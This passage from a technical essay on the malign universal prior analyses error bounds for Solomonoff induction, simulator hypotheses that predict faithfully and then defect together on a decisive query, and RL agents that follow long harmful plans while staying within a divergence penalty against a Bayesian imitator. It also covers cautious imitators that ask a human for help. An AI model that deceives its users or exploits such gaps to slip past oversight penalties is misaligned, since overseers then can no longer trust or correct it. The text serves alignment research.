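The bound does protect users when no single query matters much and corrections come quickly. Christiano described such a setting in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), for machine-learning systems that people keep retraining on new data. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect more data and retrain.

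His formal version uses two quantities. The latency k is the delay before a decision can influence later ones through retraining, so the system's decision at step t + k can draw on what it learned from everything up to step t. The stake bound ρ (rho) is the most that any one decision can change the expected final result, assuming the system makes good decisions at every later step. The goal is for the total result over T decisions to be within a constant times ρ · k · √T of what a well-behaved system would have achieved.

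ρ is defined on the assumption that everything goes right afterward, so it excludes any damage that later good decisions would repair. This makes premise 4 exact, because a query is decisive if the damage remaining after the best possible recovery is large compared with everything else at stake. Suppose a predictor recommends the wrong vaccine. If trials expose the mistake within a month and the factory can switch, the remaining damage is about a month of production. If an epidemic spreads during that month, the remaining damage includes the deaths. The false answer is the same in both cases, so whether premise 4 holds depends on the users' circumstances.

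Latency matters to Solomonoff induction as well. Suppose that the truth is deterministic and that each outcome reaches the predictor k steps after the prediction, so k = 1 means in time for the next one. Take the user's wrong guesses in order, and pick out the first, then every kth one after it. By the time of each guess we have picked, the outcome of the previous one has come in. Each picked guess therefore removes at least half of the surviving weight before the next, and there can be at most log2(1/r) of them. The total number of wrong guesses is at most

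k · log2(1/r).

With a 20-bit allowance and daily forecasts that users can check only after 30 days, the limit is 600 wrong guesses instead of 20. If each wrong guess loses one unit and the forecasts continue for 30 years, users lose at most about 5.5 percent of the total at stake, which they survive even though the service may be poor.

Christiano's bound grows with the number of decisions, while the Solomonoff bound doesn't. His learner improves by small adjustments, and the guarantee for such a learner requires convex (bowl-shaped) loss functions. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but he expects a similar result to hold for them on heuristic grounds.

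Whether stakes are low also depends on the world outside the predictor. Christiano's definition requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the retraining process or take control of resources from people. He adds that low stakes don't guarantee safety if people can't understand what a system is doing. Things could then get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", each too obscure for anyone to object to.

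### How feedback can fail

Feedback doesn't protect the user if it comes after the harm, comes when nobody can act on it, or never comes.

In the sealed-room example that Jessica Taylor describes in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, the predictor receives what the person in the room wrote a year after the users have read its forecast, so the feedback comes after the harm. The whole text can count as one symbol, so one confident false forecast may incur 20 bits of error without exceeding a 20-bit bound. The users could wait for the real text before acting, but then the forecast would be useless to them.

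Practicing on less important questions in ten sealed rooms would not help, because simulators interested in the eleventh room would forecast correctly in the first ten. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a long period of passive observation is no defense against such attackers.

Taylor also considers a predictor that reasons about where in the universe its own computation is taking place. Suppose an alien civilization builds many copies of this predictor, gives each one the users' data, and follows the data with a message of its own choosing. Most predictors with this history will receive the aliens' message next, so the users' predictor, which can't tell which one it is, will forecast that message. The copies need not be simulations. Taylor imagines planets that the aliens run as "zoos", where they use tiny machines to control what real people in real rooms write. The forecast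 comes true in every zoo and is false only in the original room, as the users there discover at the end of the year.

One possible repair is to give more prior weight to predictors whose decisions affect a large part of the universe. Taylor objects that this requires knowing which parts of the universe are important before doing any induction. If the measure of importance is slightly wrong, the aliens can exploit the mistake, for example by giving their zoos access to a region that is worthless but scores highly. She reports that Christiano was pessimistic about the idea too. A commenter replies that nobody needs to define importance by hand, because an agent with the right goals would act as if its choice mattered, even if it might be one of many copies whose choices don't. But the commenter acknowledges that if the agent learns its goals by predicting a human teacher, simulators who corrupt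 the predictions can corrupt the goals.

Users get no feedback on a forecast of something that will not happen. People who used the prior to choose goals for the entire future might ask what humanity would conclude after a thousand years of reflection, and then act on the forecast instead of reflecting. No text ever arrives to test the forecast, so no hypothesis loses any share of the probability. Simulators could lie on 50 such queries and keep their whole advantage.

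Observations may also fail to show whether the advice was good. A government that adopts one of two economic policies never sees what would have followed from the other. Christiano allows for a milder form of this problem in his low-stakes setting, where the best decision may depend on facts that stay unknown for years. He settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as a well-behaved system would be expected to do, without a guarantee for every possible course of events.

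Fast feedback doesn't help when nobody can act on it. Engineers who launch a rocket because of a false forecast may see the error in the first seconds of flight, while the rocket is still intact, but have no way to steer it. The false answer may also remove the users' ability to respond. If they run a program that recreates the simulators, as in Xu's example, they might discover within an hour that the forecast was false, and the predictor would lower the weight of the hypotheses responsible, but the program would already be running.

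### Can enough data remove the danger?

The review quoted earlier, by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, argued from Solomonoff induction's long-run guarantee that simulators have no freedom to exert influence. He concluded that the problem of malign agents "must go away" if users give the predictor enough data before asking it for any output. He added that nobody can know how much is enough, because the guarantee contains a constant that no program can compute. He inferred that malign hypotheses are dangerous only where the guarantee does not hold, mainly in worlds that react to the predictions.

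A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 makes his objection precise. The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* states it for two forecasters who start with different beliefs and watch the same data forever. If the first gives probability zero only to events that the second also gives probability zero, then the second assigns probability one to their forecasts merging. This means that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event, including events that concern the entire infinite future, shrinks to zero.

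Solomonoff induction satisfies the condition as the first forecaster, with μ as the second, because dominance means that any event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore apply the theorem to every computable μ. The theorem covers, for example, the event that the data will at some point depart from what μ allows. This event has probability zero under μ, so its probability under ξ must tend to zero.

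If all the hypotheses are deterministic, this probability is the combined share of those that will ever make a false prediction, and we can prove without the theorem that it vanishes. Each such hypothesis loses all its weight at its first false prediction. Group these hypotheses by the step at which that happens. The weights of the groups add up to at most one, so the total weight of the groups not yet eliminated must shrink toward zero. The true hypothesis keeps its weight, so their share shrinks toward zero too.

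Before writing *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth thought that the universal distribution was "doing epistemics properly", so its beliefs would follow reality and not be unduly open to attack. The result supports this intuition. Both the intuition and Wentworth's objection are correct in the limit, but users have a finite amount of data.

The theorem gives no rate at which the forecasts merge, and no computable rate exists. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* explains this with the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate. Turing machines, which are simple model computers, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps before stopping if they have two symbols and five states. For six states, the longest known run is too long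 to write out in ordinary digits. A hypothesis can predict correctly until such a computation finishes and then deviate. If a predictor considers every program up to a certain length, and one of them is correct, it may take roughly the busy beaver time for that length to rule out the last wrong one.

The slow decline does little harm in the case of switches that somebody writes into a program, because their total weight is small from the start. It matters more for simulators with a large malign-to-true ratio. Suppose their odds against the truth are 2^100 to one and they all defect at the billionth step. Those odds are unchanged when the predictor makes its billionth forecast, and they drop to zero one observation later. The merging theorem still holds for this sequence, but the share of hypotheses that will ever deviate falls to zero only because they deviate.

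### How much data would be enough

Rathmanner and Hutter also report a bound for single predictions. If μ is deterministic, the mixture's probability of a wrong prediction at step n is at most

C · 2^(−K(n)),

where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of the number n, and C depends on μ but not on n. They give a matching lower limit of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. An odd consequence is that more data can make the predictor slightly less sure. After a million ones in a row, it gives a 0 more probability than after 982,093 ones, because "switch after a million" is the shorter instruction. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the probability is negligible in both cases.

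It is negligible for a string of ones because μ is very simple and C is small. The size of C in general follows from an argument about descriptions. Let W be the total weight of the hypotheses that make their first false prediction at step n. These weights, one for each n, add up to at most one, and a program that contains μ can approximate them from below by running the other hypotheses and comparing. Such a list of weights also works as a code for numbers, in which n takes about log2(1/W) bits in addition to the K(μ) bits that describe μ. W therefore can't be much larger than 2^(K(μ) − K(n)). The surviving weight is always at least 2^(−K(μ)), so the probability of a wrong prediction is at most about

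2^(2K(μ) − K(n)).

To guarantee an error probability below 1 percent, K(n) must exceed 2K(μ) by about 7 bits. If μ takes 100 bits to describe, K(n) must be about 207 bits, which requires n to have around 60 digits or more. If μ takes a million bytes, which is Xu's estimate of the information in the observations of someone facing an important decision, n would need nearly 5 million digits. Even among steps that late, the guarantee doesn't cover those with short descriptions, so simulators could still deviate at a round-numbered step.

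These figures are for the worst case. If the malign-to-true ratio is one to a thousand, a user who picks the likelier answer is safe from defection once the other false hypotheses have dropped out, perhaps after a modest amount of data. If the ratio is 2^100 to one, more data can help only if it prompts the simulators to defect before anything important depends on the forecast.

### Missing information or catastrophe

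Christiano replied to Wentworth that malign behavior requires only some important decisions on which users can't get feedback and malign agents in the prior who can recognize those decisions. Such agents would defect only on those decisions, regardless of the long-run guarantee. He agreed that a malign universal prior would not matter if users got feedback on all important decisions and had time to recover from a catastrophe. He also thought the problem was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, because it arises only when the predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its prior, a situation people should want to avoid anyway.

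Wentworth liked the emphasis on feedback and thought it came closer to the main issue than his own explanation. But he took feedback to mean information about which decision is correct, and he didn't think catastrophes were central. He argued that users who have this information can build a training set and use it to eliminate the malign hypotheses before they ask the predictor for anything. The plan fails if the malign agents can recognize a class of decisions where nobody can tell which choice is correct, whether or not a mistake there would be disastrous.

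Christiano answered that users need to know which inputs to train on as well as which decision they want. They could search beforehand for inputs on which a system would misbehave and train it on them, as in adversarial training. Or they could wait for such inputs to turn up in use and correct the system then, which is acceptable only if no single mistake is catastrophic. If neither is possible, users who would recognize the right answer in every case could still die the first time a dangerous input arrives. More realistically, he added, many systems would meet such inputs at about the same time, in a first wave. In the earlier calculation, this raises k. If a thousand users act on the same defection before any outcome comes in, a thousand false answers lead to only one loss of share.

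For plain Solomonoff induction, Christiano's point seems stronger. A training set removes only hypotheses that make a false prediction within it, and feedback on symbol 500 tests only what they predict for that symbol. Simulators who have worked out which symbol the decision depends on can tell practice from the real case by its position in the sequence, however similar the questions are. Practice would lead them to make a detectable error only if they were unsure which query was real, and then premise 3 would already have failed.

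Wentworth is right, though, that missing information is dangerous even without a catastrophe. Suppose users rely on a predictor for 10,000 minor decisions, each with a stake of 1, and can never find out which choices were right. Simulators who dominate the posterior could mislead them every time, causing a total loss of 10,000, without losing any posterior weight. The users of the doomed rocket learn the truth almost at once but still lose everything. Either missing feedback or a single catastrophic decision is enough to defeat the protection that the bound seems to offer.

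## Where the bound itself fails

A defection on a decisive query stays within the total error bound, because the predictor still makes few errors overall. But the theorem does not usefully limit even the number of errors when the world reacts to the forecasts, when the predictor has to choose actions, or when it only approximates the mixture.

### When the world reacts to the forecasts

Solomonoff induction averages over every computable hypothesis but is not computable, so a world that depends on its forecasts may match none of its hypotheses. In his review, Wentworth described a world where someone copies the predictor, uses the copy to find out what the original will forecast, and makes the opposite happen. A user who guesses the bit forecast as more likely is then wrong at every step. No program can generate this sequence, because if one did, the theorem would limit the number of wrong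 guesses to the length of that program.

The opponent can't keep the predictor confident in false answers, though. The mixture gives the actual bit a probability of at most one half at every step, so its log loss over n steps is at least n bits. The fair coin, a hypothesis in the mixture, has a log loss of exactly n bits. By dominance, the mixture's loss can exceed the coin's by no more than the few bits it takes to describe a coin, so its forecasts must settle close to one half, where they are useless but rarely mislead anyone badly.

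The theorem still applies to a world that depends on only a few of the predictor's answers. Suppose an otherwise computable, deterministic world depends on the predictor's answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Some program stores those ten answers in a list and generates the same sequence, so the limit on wrong guesses rises by little more than ten. If a government acts on a yes-or-no forecast every day for 30 years, the list needs about 11,000 bits. The limit then rises by about one error per forecast, so it allows every forecast to be wrong.

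Wentworth thought this explained why malign agents in the prior are dangerous only in some environments. They need outside help, such as feedback loops or other agents in the world, to take over. Researchers already knew that the theory works poorly when the predictor is part of the world it predicts. He therefore expected a better theory of such worlds to remove the malign agents too, without separate work.

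Christiano doubted this. He considered replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. It answers at random where necessary to avoid contradictions. For example, it can consistently give each bit a probability of one half against the opponent who always does the opposite. A predictor built on this oracle could include reactive worlds among its hypotheses, but Christiano thought it would have "an identical problem" with malign agents. He added that a creature that only estimated features of the universal prior by mathematical reasoning would also be vulnerable, even in a computable universe.

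Christiano seems to be right that a reactive world is not necessary, since A, B and C misled the predictor by defecting together on a computable sequence that did not depend on its forecasts.

Kosoy took a position between the two. In her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, hypotheses have no bridge rules for simulators to compress. She claimed that this removes the malign hypotheses' "astronomical advantage" in complexity, but not the hypotheses themselves. Christiano agreed that it removes one advantage, but considered this separate from Wentworth's point about worlds that break the theorem's conditions.

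### Defections that come true

Simulators can also escape correction when their forecasts influence the outcome. For example, a sound bank might have a 1 percent chance of failing this month if nobody published a forecast. Simulators who dominate the posterior put the chance at 99 percent. Depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails as predicted.

The simulators lose almost nothing because they assigned 99 percent probability to what happened. A hypothesis that describes the bank correctly but leaves out the depositors' reaction assigned it 1 percent, so the odds shift by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits, in the simulators' favor. If the depositors had ignored the forecast and the bank had survived, the odds would have shifted against the simulators by the same factor.

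A hypothesis that also describes the depositors' reaction would do as well as the simulators, because it too would predict a run on the bank once the forecast was out. The bank's failure is therefore not evidence for one over the other. A forecast that the bank would survive would also have come true, so accuracy alone doesn't favor the forecast that leaves the bank standing.

A defection could also give the simulators control of the predictor's sensor, for instance by leading users to run a program that recreates them. The recreated simulators could then feed the predictor exactly the data their hypothesis predicts. As long as they did, the hypothesis would lose no posterior weight, and the predictor would have made hardly any errors on the data it received.

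### When the predictor chooses actions

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extends Solomonoff's mixture from predicting to acting. The hypotheses become environments, which take in an agent's actions and return observations and rewards. Hutter's agent, AIXI, weights environments by simplicity and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture.

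Hutter worked out an error bound for a simple task. The agent guesses the next bit of a deterministic sequence, receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and aims only at the next reward. If K is the complexity of the sequence, the number of wrong guesses is less than

2^(K + O(1)),

where O(1) is a constant that depends on the universal machine. For a sequence of 20 bits, this is about a million times a constant factor. A passive predictor makes at most about 20 wrong guesses on the same sequence.

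Each wrong guess by a passive predictor eliminates at least half of the surviving weight, because its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to one and it guesses the more probable bit. The agent instead compares the probability of a reward if it guesses 0 with the probability of a reward if it guesses 1. These two need not add up to one, because some environments give no reward for either guess. If they are 1 percent and 0.9 percent, the agent guesses 0, and when no reward arrives it eliminates only 1 percent of the weight.

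An example with invented weights shows how slow this can be. Suppose there are 1,000 environments with equal weight. In the true one, guessing 1 always earns the reward. Each of the other 999 gives a reward only for guessing 0 at one particular step, a different one for each environment, from step 1 to step 999. At step 1, either guess has one chance in a thousand of a reward. If the agent breaks ties in favor of 0, it gets nothing and eliminates one environment, and this repeats through step 999. A passive predictor with 1,000 equally weighted deterministic hypotheses would make at most nine wrong guesses.

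Hutter's proof shows that it can't get much worse than this. The agent prefers a wrong guess only if the environments that predict a reward for it have at least as much weight as the true environment. When no reward comes, all of those environments are ruled out, so the number of wrong guesses can't exceed the total weight divided by the weight of the true environment. Hutter had "the strong feeling (but only weak arguments)" that a much better limit, proportional to K, holds for this task. He could not construct a sequence on which the real mixture does worse than that.

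Hutter showed that, for environments in general, no bound that depends only on the complexity K can be better than 2^K. Suppose a lock has about a million combinations, each taking about 20 bits to describe, and only the right one earns a reward. Whatever order an agent tries them in, the right combination could be the last. Hutter called the bound trivial, because the interesting part of an agent's life is far shorter than 2^K steps. He pointed out that it could still become useful once the agent's observations contained most of the information about its environment, since the conditional complexity K(μ|x) would then replace K.

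Some environments allow no recovery from a mistake. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, the agent's first action leads either to a reward at every later step or to none ever again, and the agent has no way to know which action is which. Any fixed choice is catastrophic in one of the two possible worlds. Hutter therefore suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, because he thought an agent should not be blamed much for a mistake it had too little information to avoid. A wrong first action then counts as one error. This measure is fairer to the agent, but like the total error bound, it gives an error the same weight however much the user loses by it.

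### Universal priors that mislead an agent

The choice of universal machine changes a passive predictor's number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and scale rewards so that the best possible total is 1. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the original mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. A new mixture gives ν a weight of ½ and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new mixture is also universal.

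Suppose ε is 0.01. While the agent follows the policy, ν and the original mixture predict the same observations, so the posterior share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent. The agent therefore expects a total reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01, if it departs from the policy. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from the policy, it will follow the policy, even if the policy is to press the same button every day and something far better is available.

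Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Environment ν is even better placed than a simulator hypothesis that predicts faithfully until the decisive query, because it influences every action without ever making a false prediction that the agent can test. The agent can predict the results of its own actions almost perfectly, and the errors concern only actions it never takes. A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* similarly suggests that simulators' threats may remain credible for longer than their promises. A user finds out whether a promise was true by doing what the simulators want, but a threat may concern only what happens to users who refuse.

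Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Every program on the altered machine begins with m extra bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's first m actions. All scramblings have equal weight, so the agent expects the same observations whatever it does, and every policy looks equally good. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than m bits.

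The theory doesn't rule out these constructions, but an ordinary programming language may not give much weight to an environment like ν. Simulators exploiting the same gap would still depend on the malign-to-true ratio. Leike and Hutter mention that extra exploration can reduce the problem, since an agent that sometimes tries other actions would discover that ν was false. But exploration is dangerous in a world like Hutter's heaven and hell, where one wrong action forfeits all future reward.

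### When the predictor is an approximation

Any predictor people can build has to approximate the mixture. A simple approximation considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. According to one commenter under Wyeth's post, this predictor has the usual kind of error bound, in which its log loss exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most that program's complexity. Another commenter replied that this bound, like the original, allows programs to time their false predictions. If the true hypothesis is too slow to be included, the bound holds only relative to the best program that is fast enough.

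Kosoy argued in a review of Xu's post that simulators could threaten many predictors besides Solomonoff's. In her view, the attack requires a predictor that prefers simple explanations, considers hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations, and can reason well enough to work out what simulators would do. Christiano objected that a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its computing power badly. Kosoy answered that the predictor could infer the simulators' behavior without running them. Christiano agreed that this would be less wasteful, but still thought it was a bad way to learn about the world.

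Even without simulators, a computable predictor loses the original guarantee. Neth (2022) shows this in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* with an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Consider a sequence that starts with 0, where each later bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. This is the opponent who always does the opposite, but the predictor is now computable, so the sequence is computable too. After the first bit, the predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

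The program for this sequence is little more than the predictor's program plus an instruction to output the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe, exact Solomonoff induction would make only slightly more than 10,000 wrong guesses on the sequence. The approximation guesses wrong at every step after the first. Such sequences are peculiar, but anyone with a copy of the predictor could produce one.

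Neth's main concern is agreement between predictors. Two exact Solomonoff predictors based on different machines almost surely converge on the same forecasts, by the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. The theorem requires the predictors to assign zero probability to the same events, but two approximations may not, because each treats a different sequence as impossible. Neth applies a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart, which implies that one of the approximations may then have to give positive probability to polarization, where shared evidence drives the two toward maximal disagreement. Researchers could insist that all approximations treat the same events as impossible, but they would then have to rule out some computable sequences in advance.

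### How much a small gap can hide

Trained neural networks may be the approximations that matter most in practice. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor ρ (rho) trained to minimize log loss on sequences drawn from a mixture ξ. Perfect training would reproduce ξ, but real training leaves a gap of η (eta) bits, the average extra log loss of ρ over a whole sequence drawn from ξ.

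For any true hypothesis μ, they prove that the total squared error, counted over every symbol, is at most about

1.1 · (K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ)),

if we take the prior weight as exactly 2^(−K(μ)). Suppose the gap is only a thousandth of a bit. For a hypothesis of 20 bits, the limit is about 1,170, compared with 14 for the exact mixture. For a hypothesis of 100 bits, the second term is about 10^27. Li and Teng show that this term is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many hypotheses.

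The gap has much less effect on average. If the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, the gap adds at most 0.69 · η to the expected total error, or 0.0007 in this example. Both results can hold because a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a million can have an extra error of a thousand while raising the average by only a thousandth. A test that averages over many tasks could therefore miss the problem.

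The worst-case construction uses a deterministic true sequence whose opening stretch, or prefix, has a small probability q under the mixture. After this prefix, a fair coin replaces the next N forecasts along the true sequence, and every other forecast stays the same. A sequence drawn from the mixture begins with the prefix with probability q, and each altered forecast adds at most one bit of log loss, so the expected gap is at most q · N bits. On the true sequence, however, the prefix always appears, and each altered forecast adds one half to the squared error.

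If the mixture gives the prefix a probability q of 2^(−30), about one in a billion, a gap of a thousandth of a bit allows more than a million altered forecasts, whose squared errors add up to about 537,000. A tester drawing sequences from the mixture would need about a billion of them to expect to see the prefix once.

Li and Teng prove that their worst-case bound is tight by using sequences that begin with m ones, a zero and m bits that no short program can produce, followed by zeros forever. The mixture gives such an opening a probability close to the prior weight of the whole sequence, so the damage reaches the bound, up to a constant factor. They developed the proofs with AI tools and then checked them, and the rare-prefix argument is short enough to verify by hand.

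Li and Teng do not mention simulators, but their construction closely resembles a defection, because the predictor behaves ideally until it reaches a rare trigger and then fails. Replacing the fair coin with a false answer given 99.9 percent confidence would add at most 10 bits at each altered forecast, so the same gap allows more than 100,000 confident false answers after the prefix. The failure may also be harder to correct than a defection. Feedback lowers the posterior share of a hypothesis that lied, but a flaw in ρ has no posterior share to lose, so it will keep producing false answers unless somebody retrains the predictor. Unlike a simulator's defection, an accidental flaw has no tendency to appear where it would do the most harm.

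Li and Teng suggest giving important but rare tasks more weight in training. If a family of tasks has a total prior weight of one in a million, the gap's contribution to its average error can be on the order of a million times η. If the trainers devote 1 percent of the training data to that family, the contribution falls to the order of a hundred times η. This only works if they know which tasks will be important, so it doesn't help with a decisive query that nobody foresees. Li and Teng also show that training with a loss that penalizes very large losses on individual sequences more heavily weakens the dependence on rarity, although that guarantee includes a term that grows slowly with sequence length.

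### An agent held close to an imitator

A bounded divergence can also fail to protect users when an agent can choose where it diverges. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a reward. If the reward differs even slightly from what the designers want, the agent can behave very badly. A common safeguard is to penalize the agent for diverging from a policy that the designers trust. According to the paper, the trusted policy for current language models is a purely predictive model.

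Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory to prove that this safeguard becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that this happens because the agent can exploit unusual possibilities that the Bayesian imitator is not confident enough to rule out.

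Dominance, the inequality behind the total error bound, implies that an agent can follow a long harmful plan while diverging little from the imitator. Suppose the imitator gives a posterior weight of one in a million to the hypothesis that the person would carry out a certain harmful plan of 10,000 steps. An agent that follows the whole plan diverges from the imitator by at most log2(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, in total. That averages 0.002 bits a step, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty. If the real person would never carry out the plan, the agent's divergence from the person's own policy is infinite, so a penalty based on that policy would have prevented the plan.

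Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the formal results are "plausibly relevant in practice". They acknowledged that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

They propose instead a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action little or no probability if, under some plausible hypothesis, the person would never take it. They prove that, with a cautious enough setting, a penalty for diverging from this imitator constrains the agent at least as strongly as a penalty for diverging from the person's policy. Because the imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, the agent must sometimes be free to choose no action, and a human may have to step in.

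## Asking for help when hypotheses disagree

Solomonoff induction weights each answer by the posterior probability of the hypotheses that predict it, so simulators whose hypotheses hold nearly all of the posterior can override the true hypothesis on a decisive query. The main proposal for preventing this is a predictor that answers only when all the plausible hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a source the user trusts. If the truth is one of the plausible hypotheses, a defection creates a disagreement, so the predictor asks for help before anyone acts on the false answer.

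*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) works this out for a program that imitates a person, the "demonstrator". The pessimistic imitator described above comes from this paper, which the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announced.

### How the imitator decides

At each step, either the imitator or the demonstrator chooses an action. Each hypothesis is a policy the demonstrator might be following, and gives a probability to every action after any history. The prior can be much like Solomonoff's, with each policy's weight set by the length of its program. If it includes only programs that run in linear time, a computer can carry out the whole calculation. The imitator updates the posterior only on the demonstrator's actions, since its own actions are no evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

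1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior share.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose share is at least α (alpha) times the combined share of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities, and use the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose four hypotheses have shares of 60, 30, 9 and 1 percent, and α is 0.05. The last one would need a share of at least 5 percent to be considered, so the imitator ignores it. Under the other three, the chance that the person would send a certain email is 90, 80 and 20 percent. The imitator sends the email 20 percent of the time, holds it back 10 percent of the time, and asks the person the remaining 70 percent of the time. A weighted average of the hypotheses would send it about 80 percent of the time.

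Suppose that the demonstrator is deterministic, that defectors hold all but a millionth of the posterior, and that α is one in ten million. When the defectors all predict the same false answer, the true hypothesis assigns probability zero to that answer, and the defectors assign probability zero to the right one. The imitator is therefore certain to ask for help, and the person's reply eliminates every hypothesis that predicted the false answer.

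A single kept hypothesis can block an action but can't force one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* summarizes the rule as "Don't do anything I might never do".

### What the theorems guarantee

The protection lasts only while the true hypothesis is among those kept. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of it ever being dropped is at most α/w, where w is its prior weight. This follows from the earlier result that the expected value of the inverse of its posterior share never rises. If w is one in a thousand and α is one in 100,000, the true hypothesis is kept forever with a probability of at least 99 percent. When the demonstrator is deterministic, the true hypothesis's share never falls, so it is never dropped for any α up to w.

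A commenter under the post gave an example of what happens if α is too large. There are 10 billion equally weighted policies, and one is true. The rest behave well until the demonstrator is distracted, and then kill the demonstrator. With α at one in 10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 policies and breaks ties arbitrarily, so the true policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, and the imitator almost certainly attacks without asking for help. With α at one in 100 billion, it keeps all 10 billion policies, including the true one, and asks for help when the others would attack.

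The commenter added that after a successful attack, the imitator's requests would go unanswered. Only the hypotheses that had predicted this would survive, so the imitator would conclude that the demonstrator's policy had always been to get killed.

As long as the true hypothesis is among those the imitator is considering, the imitator never chooses an action itself with more than the demonstrator's probability. The demonstrator acts when asked, so if the imitator asks with probability θ, the total probability of any action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. A single disastrous action can therefore become at most twice as likely.

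Small increases compound over a long sequence, however. If the imitator asks on 1 percent of steps, an event that takes a particular series of 1,000 actions could become up to 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, times as likely. The paper's theorem about whole sequences is therefore weak. It limits the chance of an event under the imitator, given its chance p under the demonstrator, but as p shrinks the limit falls only about as fast as 1/(log(1/p))³. With two actions, 1,000 steps, and the values of w and α above, the limit is below 1 percent only when p is less than about 10^(−730,000,000). The theorem is much more useful for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because these remain impossible as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set that the imitator considers.

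These results about events require that an action has the same effects whoever chooses it. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that a user's action and the same action by a machine are not physically identical events, and that an attacker might exploit the difference.

The theorem about requests shows that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over an infinite future, has an expected value of at most

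A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. The chance of asking must therefore shrink toward zero, but the requests need not stop. If the chance at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would have a finite sum, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation involves four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client quits if the recommendations differ too much from what that client wants. The imitator has 531,441 models of how the agent chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, or on roughly 4 percent of the 12,000 or so steps per run when a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit. If all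 the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes for this problem is about 10^50, so the imitator can do far better than the proven limit. However, none of the models in the experiment was deceptive.

### Why the number of requests can be enormous

Christiano replied to the post with a case in which constant requests for help seem unavoidable. There are N equally weighted hypotheses about a deterministic person, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the true one predicts a different action. On each of the other decisions, one false hypothesis predicts a wrong action, and all the other hypotheses predict the right one. Nobody knows in advance which decision is the dangerous one.

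Each time, one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest, and the predictor can't tell whether that hypothesis is right. It therefore has to keep asking for help until the joint defection. A predictor that ignored any hypothesis that disagreed with all the rest would avoid these requests but then make the catastrophic choice.

The following table compares a majority vote with a predictor that asks whenever any hypothesis disagrees, for 1,024 equally weighted deterministic hypotheses.

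| When the false hypotheses err | Wrong guesses by majority vote | Requests by the cautious predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the surviving hypotheses err at each step | up to 10 | 10 |
| One errs at each step | at most 1 | 1,023 |
| All err at the same step | 1 | 1 |

The majority vote stays within the earlier limit of log2(1/w) wrong guesses, which is 10 here. The cautious predictor never errs, but each request may remove only one hypothesis. If it ignores every hypothesis with less prior weight than the truth, at most 1/w hypotheses are left, because the weights add up to at most one. Whenever these hypotheses disagree, at least one is false and the person's answer eliminates it, so there can be nearly 1/w requests.

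The count thus rises from log2(1/w) errors to 1/w requests for help. For a true hypothesis of 20 bits, it rises from 20 to about a million, and for one of 100 bits, from 100 to about 10^30. Cohen and colleagues compare their case to a predictor that follows only the hypothesis with the most weight, and whose errors also grow with 1/w. The limit they prove is higher still. It grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w, because α has to be smaller than w, and they don't know whether a better limit exists.

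Christiano thought the right model of a human demonstrator probably has a prior weight w below 2^(−10^14). In that case, 1/w has more than 30 trillion digits.

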